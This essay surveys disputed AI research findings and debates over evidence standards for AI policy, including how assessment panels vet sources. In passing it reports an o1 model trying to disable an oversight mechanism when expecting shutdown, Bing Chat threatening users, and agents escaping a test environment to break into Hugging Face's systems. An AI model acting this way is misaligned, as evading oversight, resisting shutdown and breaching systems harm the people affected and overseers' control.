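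Lawsen's other main objection was weaker. Models produce text in small units called tokens, and the models in Apple's tests could write at most 64,000. According to the first version of the reply, they would run out of room with more than six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. Commenters pointed out that this calculation wrongly assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. In the corrected version, there is room for 12 disks.

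Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The reply was also an unreviewed preprint, and an AI model, Claude Opus, wrote most of it, though Lawsen notes that the mistaken assumption came from a human reader of the draft.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the list of moves. Nearly all the programs were right, though he ran too few trials to report exact rates. This shows that the models could produce the method, but the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and the answer had probably appeared many times in their training data.

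Both sides could be partly right, because a model can know a method and still make mistakes carrying it out. Suppose a model writes each token correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself. It would finish the five-disk puzzle (310 tokens) 73% of the time, the eight-disk one 8% of the time, and the ten-disk one almost never. Its accuracy would "collapse" even though its reasoning hadn't changed. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Apple's team found that Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on the 12-disk puzzle but got past 100 moves on the ten-disk one. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

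Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length couldn't be the obstacle, and the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing, the team used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

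*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also took the objections into account. It tested only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, almost 12 times what the eight-disk answer needs. The model's performance still collapsed, even when it could make one move at a time and see the result.

Apple's Tower of Hanoi measurements have therefore held up better than its critics expected, but its River Crossing results for six or more pairs are worthless. Some failures on smaller River Crossing puzzles were real, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. The paper's suggestion of fundamental barriers has held up worst, because reasoning models have improved greatly since June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues had listed the puzzles' narrowness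 as a limitation, but the headlines were about reasoning in general.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In July 2025 a group at MIT called NANDA, which develops technology for networks of AI agents, released a report titled *The GenAI Divide*. Its headline claim was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Fortune reported this in August as a 95% failure rate for company AI pilots, and the number soon appeared in coverage of a fall in technology shares. Most stories credited the figure simply to MIT.

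The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 5% of organisations counted as succeeding had put a custom-built or task-specific AI tool into successful use. According to the report's chart, 60% had looked into such tools and 20% had run a pilot. On those figures, 75% of the organisations that ran a pilot failed. The headline failure rate is much higher because it includes the 80% that never ran one. The same chart put successful use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT at 40%.

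Even the 75% depends on what a small group of executives remembered and on how the researchers defined success. NANDA also had an interest in the result, since its report recommended the kind of technology the group promotes, AI systems that learn and work together. Outside readers pointed out these problems within weeks from the report alone. NANDA seems not to have issued a correction, and people still quote the 95%.

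### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group in California that tests what AI models can do, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues had timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then given the same tasks to AI models. The best model at the time had a "time horizon" of about an hour, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

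Forecasters adopted the trend at once, partly because METR was well known among AI safety researchers and partly because there was nothing else like it. Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the projected horizon. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

Criticism came within two months. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both long-standing AI sceptics, argued that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary threshold. Others criticised the small number of long tasks and how METR had recruited and paid the people it timed.

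METR did some of the criticism itself. In August 2025 it checked code that an AI agent had written for 18 real software tasks. The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of its code was usable as it stood. Scores from automatic tests, which METR's time horizons mostly rely on, can therefore overstate how useful a model is. NeurIPS accepted the time horizons paper later that year, and the published title limits the claim to "Long Software Tasks".

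In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. Estimates rose for some models and fell for others. The doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131, which made the trend steeper. The original claim still held, but with a narrower scope and a different doubling time.

### METR's trial of developer speed

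In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and their colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

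News stories often reported METR's result as evidence that AI slows programmers down. METR had warned against that reading and listed conditions in its study that might not apply elsewhere, including the developers' long experience with their own code.

METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it announced that the design had stopped working. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would have missed much of the benefit. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates but couldn't tell by how much, and it began to redesign the experiment.

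This doesn't make the first result wrong. It was a careful measurement of tools that were out of date within months.

### Who found the faults

| Case | Released | Signal of prestige | Who first found the main problem | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner-Rodgers's materials study | November 2024 | MIT, praise from a Nobel laureate | An outside computer scientist | Almost six months |
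| *The Illusion of Thinking* | June 2025 | Apple | Outside readers | Days |
| *The GenAI Divide* | July 2025 | MIT | Outside readers | Weeks |
| METR's time horizons | March 2025 | METR's standing in AI safety | Outside readers, then METR | Under two months |
| METR's developer trial | July 2025 | METR's standing, a randomised design | METR | Seven months |

Outside readers checked claims fastest when the paper contained what they needed. Anyone could check whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat for three, or divide five by 20. Elkan could only ask questions, and only an institution with power over the author could get further. In the case of METR's second trial, only METR knew which tasks the developers had held back.

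Formal reviewers are not known to have found the main problem first in any of the five cases. They had little opportunity, since the claims were famous before a journal or conference had ruled on them, and *The GenAI Divide* was never a journal paper. Reviewers' reports are also mostly confidential, so reviewers for *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* may have raised doubts about the materials study that outsiders haven't seen. Famous cases also exclude any false claims that reviewers persuaded authors to drop before the public heard of them.

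## Should AI policy wait for peer-reviewed evidence?

The Congressional Research Service removed the MIT materials study from its briefing soon after MIT disowned the paper. A law that relied on a bad study would be much harder to correct. But legislators who wait until researchers have settled a question may act too late to prevent harm.

Governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, set up an international assessment to help with the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more. Its first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this choice an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make a risk impossible to mitigate, if AI's abilities suddenly jumped. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added that acting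 too early can entrench measures that don't work.

The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future systems they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An official who wants to act against fake sexual images of real people hardly faces a dilemma, whether or not the latest preprint has been reviewed. Bengio and colleagues don't mention peer review when they state the dilemma in either edition. They describe a choice between weaker and stronger evidence, and a reviewed paper can provide either.

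### The case for waiting

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has argued for waiting more plainly than most. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024), a partner at the firm, says lawmakers should keep to the existing rules for computer systems until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk". He points out that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also says he hadn't seen a meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

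Casado took the idea of marginal risk from academics, but his definition is stricter than theirs. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI made ordinary fraud ten times cheaper to commit, the academics would see a large marginal risk, but Casado might see none because fraud isn't new.

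At an event a few days before the post, Casado told a Fortune audience that, as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias", and said he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future (Fortune, 2024). His firm, a16z, does not oppose all regulation. In a podcast, it argues for rules on how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, saying that rules on development are easy to evade and quickly go out of date. Some people still support waiting. In *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) argues that practical effects should guide policy, not predictions.

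### How a high standard of proof can hide risks

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence. Their objection is that a high standard of proof leads officials to neglect some risks, because the evidence that exists is a skewed sample:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.
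- Researchers can measure some harms more easily than others. It is easy to notice a chatbot insulting a group of people, but subtler biases remain in its word associations after developers have trained it not to.
- A system can work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.
- The industry that regulation would affect pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for a big technology company or received its money.

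Peer review does little about selective publication, because reviewers can't judge a study that a company decided not to publish.

The *Challenger* example is also a fair reply to Casado's argument about GPT-2. A series of models that caused little harm is some evidence that the next model of the same kind will cause little harm too, but it is much weaker evidence about a model with new abilities.

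Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food safety, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

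They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one.

Some object that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. That is less reassuring for smaller companies, which have made no such promise and have fewer staff to write the reports. Casper and colleagues also address the worry that process rules lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happened, it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

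### Policy that generates evidence

Casper and colleagues criticise Bommasani's 2024 document, but the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The document's 17 authors wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard", but they didn't ask for that standard before every rule, and they called for more transparency and systems to detect harm early. Casper and colleagues' stronger criticism was that the document gave regulators no specific role. They also found that five of the 17 had company ties that the document didn't disclose. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

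In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a new version of their argument in the journal *Science*, this time with a list of company ties. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that policy could speed up the production of evidence so as not to be "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group recommends that governments:

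- encourage companies to test models before release, with outside help;
- require the major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments;
- monitor the harm that models cause after release;
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

The last proposal deals with an obstacle to research on AI misuse. To find out how easily people could misuse a model, a researcher often has to get around its safeguards. That usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the researcher risks losing access or facing a lawsuit.

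This brings the group close to Casper's position. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should be mandatory. Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments by independent outsiders, while the *Science* article discusses incentives for testing before release. Neither side says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a model.

### How far the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons go

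AI researchers and policymakers both warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models.

By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. The first US regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The oil industry acted similarly. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas.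 ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases show that an industry can know more about a danger than its regulators and profit from their uncertainty. That much applies to AI, because companies know things about their models that nobody outside can check. The comparison supports rules on disclosure and outside testing in particular.

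The tobacco and climate cases are weaker support for restricting AI itself. Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence and invite readers to guess their origin: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The statements sound alike, but people who are right that the evidence is missing would say the same things. Tobacco companies were dishonest because the evidence already existed and they knew it. Smoking had also been killing people for decades, so researchers could count the deaths, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Climate change is the closer match, since scientists predicted much of the damage before they could observe it.

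The comparisons also leave out false alarms. Casper and colleagues mention tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four cases the early warnings were correct. Estimating how often early warnings deserve action also requires counting the ones that proved wrong, and history books cover fewer of those.

The motives don't match neatly either, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in the California report. AI companies publish some results that make their products look dangerous. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which it had been led to expect a shutdown. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September 2026 to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal.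 David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, dismissed talk of human extinction as a "hoax". Schiff, a US senator from California, writes in a 2026 post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation".

AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own products, which no cigarette company did in 1954. But large AI companies may also benefit from regulation, since they can absorb its cost more easily than start-ups can. Policymakers should therefore be cautious about alarm from the industry as well as reassurance from its investors.

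### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Acting is worthwhile if

probability of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of acting.

In an invented example, a harm would cost society 100 units, and a measure costing 10 units would prevent half of that loss. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 10 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 20%. Officials initially put the probability at 10%. A preprint raises their estimate to 30%, and a later review that confirms the result raises it to 80%.

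| What officials know | Probability of harm | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the preprint | 10% | 5 | 10 | No |
| After the preprint | 30% | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| After a review confirms it | 80% | 40 | 10 | Yes |

Officials change their decision because of the preprint, and confirmation in peer review doesn't change it again. But the review could have undermined the preprint instead. Suppose the review will leave the probability at either 80% or 5%. If officials now put it at 30%, they must think the preprint has a one-in-three chance of holding up (1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 5% = 30%).

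Acting at once then has an expected net benefit of 15 − 10 = 5. Waiting, and acting only if review confirms the preprint, has an expected net benefit of 1/3 × (40 − 10) = 10 if the delay does no harm, so free and instant review would be worth having. Acting at once becomes the better choice if more than 37.5% of the harm the measure could have prevented occurs during the delay.

The answer also depends on whether officials can undo the measure. If they could cancel it after a bad review, having spent only 2 of the 10, acting at once would be worth about 8.7, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost less than a tenth of the benefit. If the measure were hard to undo and its full cost over the years were 20, the threshold for acting would rise to 40%. The preprint's 30% would fall short, and officials should wait.

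If the preprint's data were invented, as they probably were in the materials study, the probability goes back to 10%, and a measure that officials can't cancel has an expected loss of 5. But officials don't need to be sure that a preprint is right before they act on it. In this example, a chance of just over one in five that it will hold up is enough to justify the measure that costs 10, while the one that costs 20 needs a nearly even chance.

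The example assumes that peer review separates true claims from false ones better than it probably does. For acceptance to raise an estimate from 30% to 80%, it would have to be about nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. A conference that accepted 30% of papers with true claims could accept only about 3% of papers with false ones. Machine learning reviewers are unlikely to be that discerning, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. If acceptance were 1.5 times as likely for a true claim, it would raise the estimate from 30% to only 39%. A careful replication could justify a much larger change, so it is more often worth waiting for.

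### What the calculation leaves out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Policymakers can still calculate how likely a harm would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, and people can argue about whether it is anywhere near that likely.

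The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used estimates of this kind. It put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of global GDP a year, and the cost of doing nothing at 5%, or up to 20% if wider risks were included. If doing nothing costs 5%, cutting emissions is worth the cost when the probability of the harm multiplied by the share prevented exceeds 20%. If doing nothing costs 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. Stern could draw on decades of climate modelling, but researchers have no models of AI risk that have been tested as thoroughly.

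When deciding whether to act, officials should also consider what they might neglect as a result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that if regulators overestimate the risk of AI escaping human control, they may pay less attention to more immediate and measurable harms.

*Adaptive governance* is a common answer to the dilemma in 2026. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties openly, and revising the rules as evidence accumulates. This approach corresponds to the measure in the worked example that officials can cancel after spending 2. It has the same weakness, because governments don't always cancel measures that fail, and Bengio and colleagues described entrenchment as one of the dangers. Legislators would be more likely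 to reconsider a rule that expires unless they renew it.

Revision also requires someone to keep collecting evidence. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standard system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. Without one, the public often learns about a failure only when someone involved chooses to speak. White reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which is now pressing for more transparency. Supporters of waiting ask for observed harms like this one, which became known through the companies rather than a journal.

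Better evidence may not bring political agreement. Tran and colleagues point to research on congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited by either political side were cited by both. They also note that a 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", directs US agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. A strict reading of the order would exclude much of what companies report about their own closed models, including evidence of danger.

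Waiting can also leave officials with evidence about products that no longer exist. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls evidence about changing AI systems "perishable" and argues that the faster it goes out of date, the more often it needs renewing. A rule based on METR's 2025 trial of programming tools would have needed new data almost as soon as it took effect, whether or not a journal had reviewed the trial.

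## How do official AI assessments decide which sources to trust?

Governments that don't wait for peer review still have to choose among unreviewed sources. *Evidence certification* means deciding whether a single piece of evidence is credible enough to use, while *evidence synthesis* means weighing many pieces, some of them conflicting, to reach an overall judgement. International panels now do both for AI, partly because few ministries have the staff to do this work themselves.

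### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles, set the rules three months before the first edition came out. Because the field moves quickly, the writers could use sources that had not been peer reviewed, but they had to be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources". They also had to be open about their sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. In a press release, the government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one of the models.

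The principles left "high-quality" undefined. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, supplied six criteria. A high-quality source:

- makes an original contribution that advances the field;
- engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately;
- discusses possible objections in good faith;
- describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically;
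- points out the limitations of those methods;
- has been influential in the scientific community.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* kept the list but called the six points "indicators", which suggests that a source can lack one and still qualify. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues do not include the list, but describe a broad range of evidence published before December 2025 and a review in stages. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a later draft went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

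Five of the six points concern how a paper reads, and the sixth concerns its reputation. None covers whether anyone outside the team has seen the data or repeated the work. The MIT materials study would have done well on several of them, since its claims were original, it described a randomised experiment, and it became influential within weeks. Expert readers who see only the text cannot check the data either. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor both praised the study. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, and Autor was an informal reviewer.

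The influence test also favours well-known authors, whose papers attract more attention, and works against recent findings, which have had no time to become influential.

The series helps readers spot company evidence by putting an asterisk in its reference lists beside documents that AI companies issued and preprints written largely by their staff. In the interim edition, 36 of the first 99 references have one. Most of those 36 describe particular models, and the companies that made the models are often the only source. In a later stretch of 74 references, mostly on forecasting, computing and testing, only nine have an asterisk.

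A company paper loses its asterisk when it passes peer review. The interim edition cites OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 without one because NeurIPS accepted it, although acceptance did not change OpenAI's interest in the results. The number of asterisks is therefore a minimum count of the company sources cited.

### The UN panel's reference list

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* came out in July 2026 with 386 numbered references. Its opening pages promise "the best available evidence at the time of publication" but don't define the phrase.

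Of the panel's first 250 references, 22 are arXiv papers, five of them by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Another eight are documents issued by those companies. Most of the rest are journal articles, conference papers, official reports and economists' working papers. The share of preprints is much smaller than the roughly 40% in comments to US agencies, but besides AI the panel covers health, education, labour and human rights, fields that publish mainly in journals.

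Even these counts are approximate, because a reference shows which version the writers cited, not whether the paper passed review. The panel cites a 2022 paper on "emergent abilities" in language models as an arXiv preprint, while the interim Safety Report cites the version published in the journal *TMLR*. METR's time-horizons study appears twice, once as METR's web page and once as the NeurIPS paper. At least 20 of the first 250 entries repeat an earlier one, and one OECD report on education appears three times, so the panel relied on fewer sources than the total of 386 suggests.

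### The box on cyber capabilities

The panel warns on page 15 that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, so confidence in the results depends on "developer goodwill". Twenty pages later, a box on dangerous cyber capabilities describes what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. According to the box, advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video.

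*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the box relies entirely on Anthropic and a partner. It names three sources: Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing (which gave selected organisations early access to the model), and a post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which took part in the project.

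The reference list largely confirms this, though one of the three sources is wrong. The box cites the Glasswing announcement, the Mozilla post and a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, but not Anthropic's technical report, which appears elsewhere in the document. The Safety Report update can't support the claims about Mythos, because it came out months before the model and the box cites it only for a point about biological and other physical threats. Four of the five findings in the box, including those on OpenBSD and FFmpeg, have no citation.

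The claims could be true despite their poor sourcing. Software flaws are easier to confirm than most claims about AI because the maintainers of open-source programs publish their fixes, which the panel could have cited.

flyingpenguin also faults the panel for leaving out a test by AISLE, a security company, which in April 2026 reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with eight models that anyone can download. The panel's job includes recording disagreement, so it should have mentioned this. But the blog goes too far in calling the claim about the OpenBSD flaw "disproven". Once someone has announced a flaw, other models have an easier task than the one that found it in a whole operating system.

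The blog proposes that no claim about a model's abilities in the panel's next report should rest on the company's word alone. That rule would suit the OpenBSD and FFmpeg claims, but it would work less well for tests that only the company can run. Labeling those results, as the Safety Report does with an asterisk, would be more practical than excluding them.

The box's arithmetic also needed checking. The box reports a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes for Firefox, but going from between 20 and 30 fixes to 423 is an increase of between 1,300% and 2,000%. The executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the main text and its source use 1940. According to flyingpenguin, the summary is available in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so many officials will see the claims without the references.

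### How the IPCC handles unreviewed sources

The IPCC has been assessing climate research since 1988. Its authors give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes, for example on energy use or local adaptation projects. The procedure for such sources has several steps:

1. The chapter's authors judge the quality and validity of the source themselves before they use it.
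2. If the source is not publicly available, they send a copy to the office that supports their working group.
3. That office keeps the copy and gives it to any reviewer who asks.
4. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second.
5. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

The IPCC does not accept blogs, social media or broadcast news as sources, and it generally rules out newspapers and magazines. Early drafts may cite a paper that is still under review, but authors must drop it if no journal has accepted it by a fixed date. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, that date was 31 January 2021, about six months before publication.

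An embarrassing mistake by the IPCC did much to shape the rules. In 2007 it reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. It took the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine's account of one scientist's views. The IPCC already required its authors to check such sources, but they had not done so properly. It admitted the error in 2010 and tightened its procedures in 2011.

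After choosing the evidence, IPCC authors rate how well it supports each finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. From these ratings they choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is good enough to support a probability, they express it in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

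These ratings would be easy to add to an AI assessment. In its list of gaps, the UN panel describes some evidence as "thin" or "insufficient", but the list has no scale to show whether thin evidence on governance, for example, is better or worse than insufficient evidence on jobs.

### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Medicine has a more explicit method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), developed by an international group of researchers that began meeting in 2000. The World Health Organization and many other bodies use it to write treatment guidelines.

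Reviewers start with a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes in older patients. They gather all the relevant studies and rate the evidence separately for each outcome, because a drug may have good evidence on strokes and poor evidence on side effects. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons, which also apply to AI research:

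| Reason to lower the rating | What reviewers look for | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | In METR's second trial of programming tools, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ without a clear explanation | The UN panel cites falling employment among young US workers in jobs exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark |
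| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | Companies test models in laboratory settings that differ from ordinary use |
| Imprecision | Small samples and wide margins of error | METR's first trial had 16 developers and an interval from 2% to 39% |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable results are missing | AI companies choose which test results to release |

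Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the known biases would have made it look smaller. Some AI harms would qualify because they are large and sudden enough to see without a randomised trial. For example, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that cheating by students with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year.

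METR's first trial shows how the method works. Suppose an official in 2026 wants to know whether AI tools slow programmers down. The evidence starts with a rating of high because the trial was randomised. The official lowers the rating one level for imprecision, because the sample was small and the interval wide. The official could lower it two more levels for indirectness, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and used tools that are now out of date. The rating for that question is then very low, although the trial was careful and accurately reported. For a question about experienced developers and early 2025 tools, the same trial would rate as moderate.

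Peer review is not a listed reason to raise or lower a rating. Reviewers judge the studies themselves, and they look for unpublished trials because journals are more likely to receive and accept positive results.

GRADE also separates its rating of the evidence from the recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, the patient would probably die without it and it might help. An AI panel could do the same for a cheap precaution against a severe harm. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel don't make recommendations, so governments would have to make them themselves.

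### What AI assessments could borrow

AI assessors could immediately adopt the IPCC's practice of keeping copies of unpublished sources. This may matter more for AI than for climate, since companies can edit or delete their web pages without leaving a record. Assessors could also publish a short note on each important unreviewed source, stating who checked it and how.

The IPCC's ban on blogs would do more harm. Under a strict version, the UN panel could not have cited Mozilla's account of its own security fixes, and neither panel could have used safety research that first appears on forums. The deadline for acceptance would also do harm, because conferences take about four months to decide on a paper, and by then the models it describes may be out of date. A better rule would let assessors use these sources but require them to check the data or code, or to state that nobody has.

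GRADE works well when many studies ask nearly the same question about a treatment that doesn't change. A pill is the same in every trial, but developers often update an AI model several times before a second team can study it. GRADE also rates evidence about effects that people have already observed. It could rate evidence on fraud or jobs, but it wouldn't help much with a catastrophe that has not happened, because almost all the evidence would be rated very low. Climate scientists consider possible futures partly through scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues have begun to do the same. The 2026 edition presents four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to acceleration.

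Panels also need rules for handling disagreement. IPCC governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the summary political weight, but the process is slow and gives each government influence over the wording. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say, though members of its advisory panel can ask to have their differing views noted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council change the UN report's wording by a two-thirds majority and including notes of dissent in the report. Voting is quicker than reaching unanimity, but a majority could soften an inconvenient finding. The notes would be more valuable than the voting rule, because they would show policymakers where experts disagree.

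### Should NeurIPS lead?

In a 2025 position paper, *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2025 *Science* article on evidence-based policy, proposes another way to reach agreement. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it shows. Many people produce evidence and the international reports have started to synthesise it, but he thinks nobody is forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS to run pilot projects modelled on the IPCC, and he rejects the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is outside the conference's role.

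Unlike a UN panel, NeurIPS already brings together tens of thousands of researchers from universities and companies who understand the technical evidence. But many of them work for the companies that regulation would affect, and others depend on those companies for funding or jobs. Questions about employment, elections or mental health also need economists, political scientists and doctors, who rarely attend. NeurIPS's record of judging papers doesn't show whether it would assess risks well, because two committees that disagree about which papers to accept might still agree about whether a particular risk is real. A pilot assessment of a narrow technical question, such as how well current tests detect dangerous abilities, would be a fair trial.

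### The US "gold standard"

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", sets rules for the science that US agencies use and produce. Under these rules, science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, falsifiable, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

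Most scientists would endorse the list as a set of aims. Applied strictly, it would rule out most company reports on closed models, but the order directs agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Peer review is only one factor, alongside study design, replicability and the reliability of the data. An agency could therefore still use a system card if it explained the card's weaknesses.

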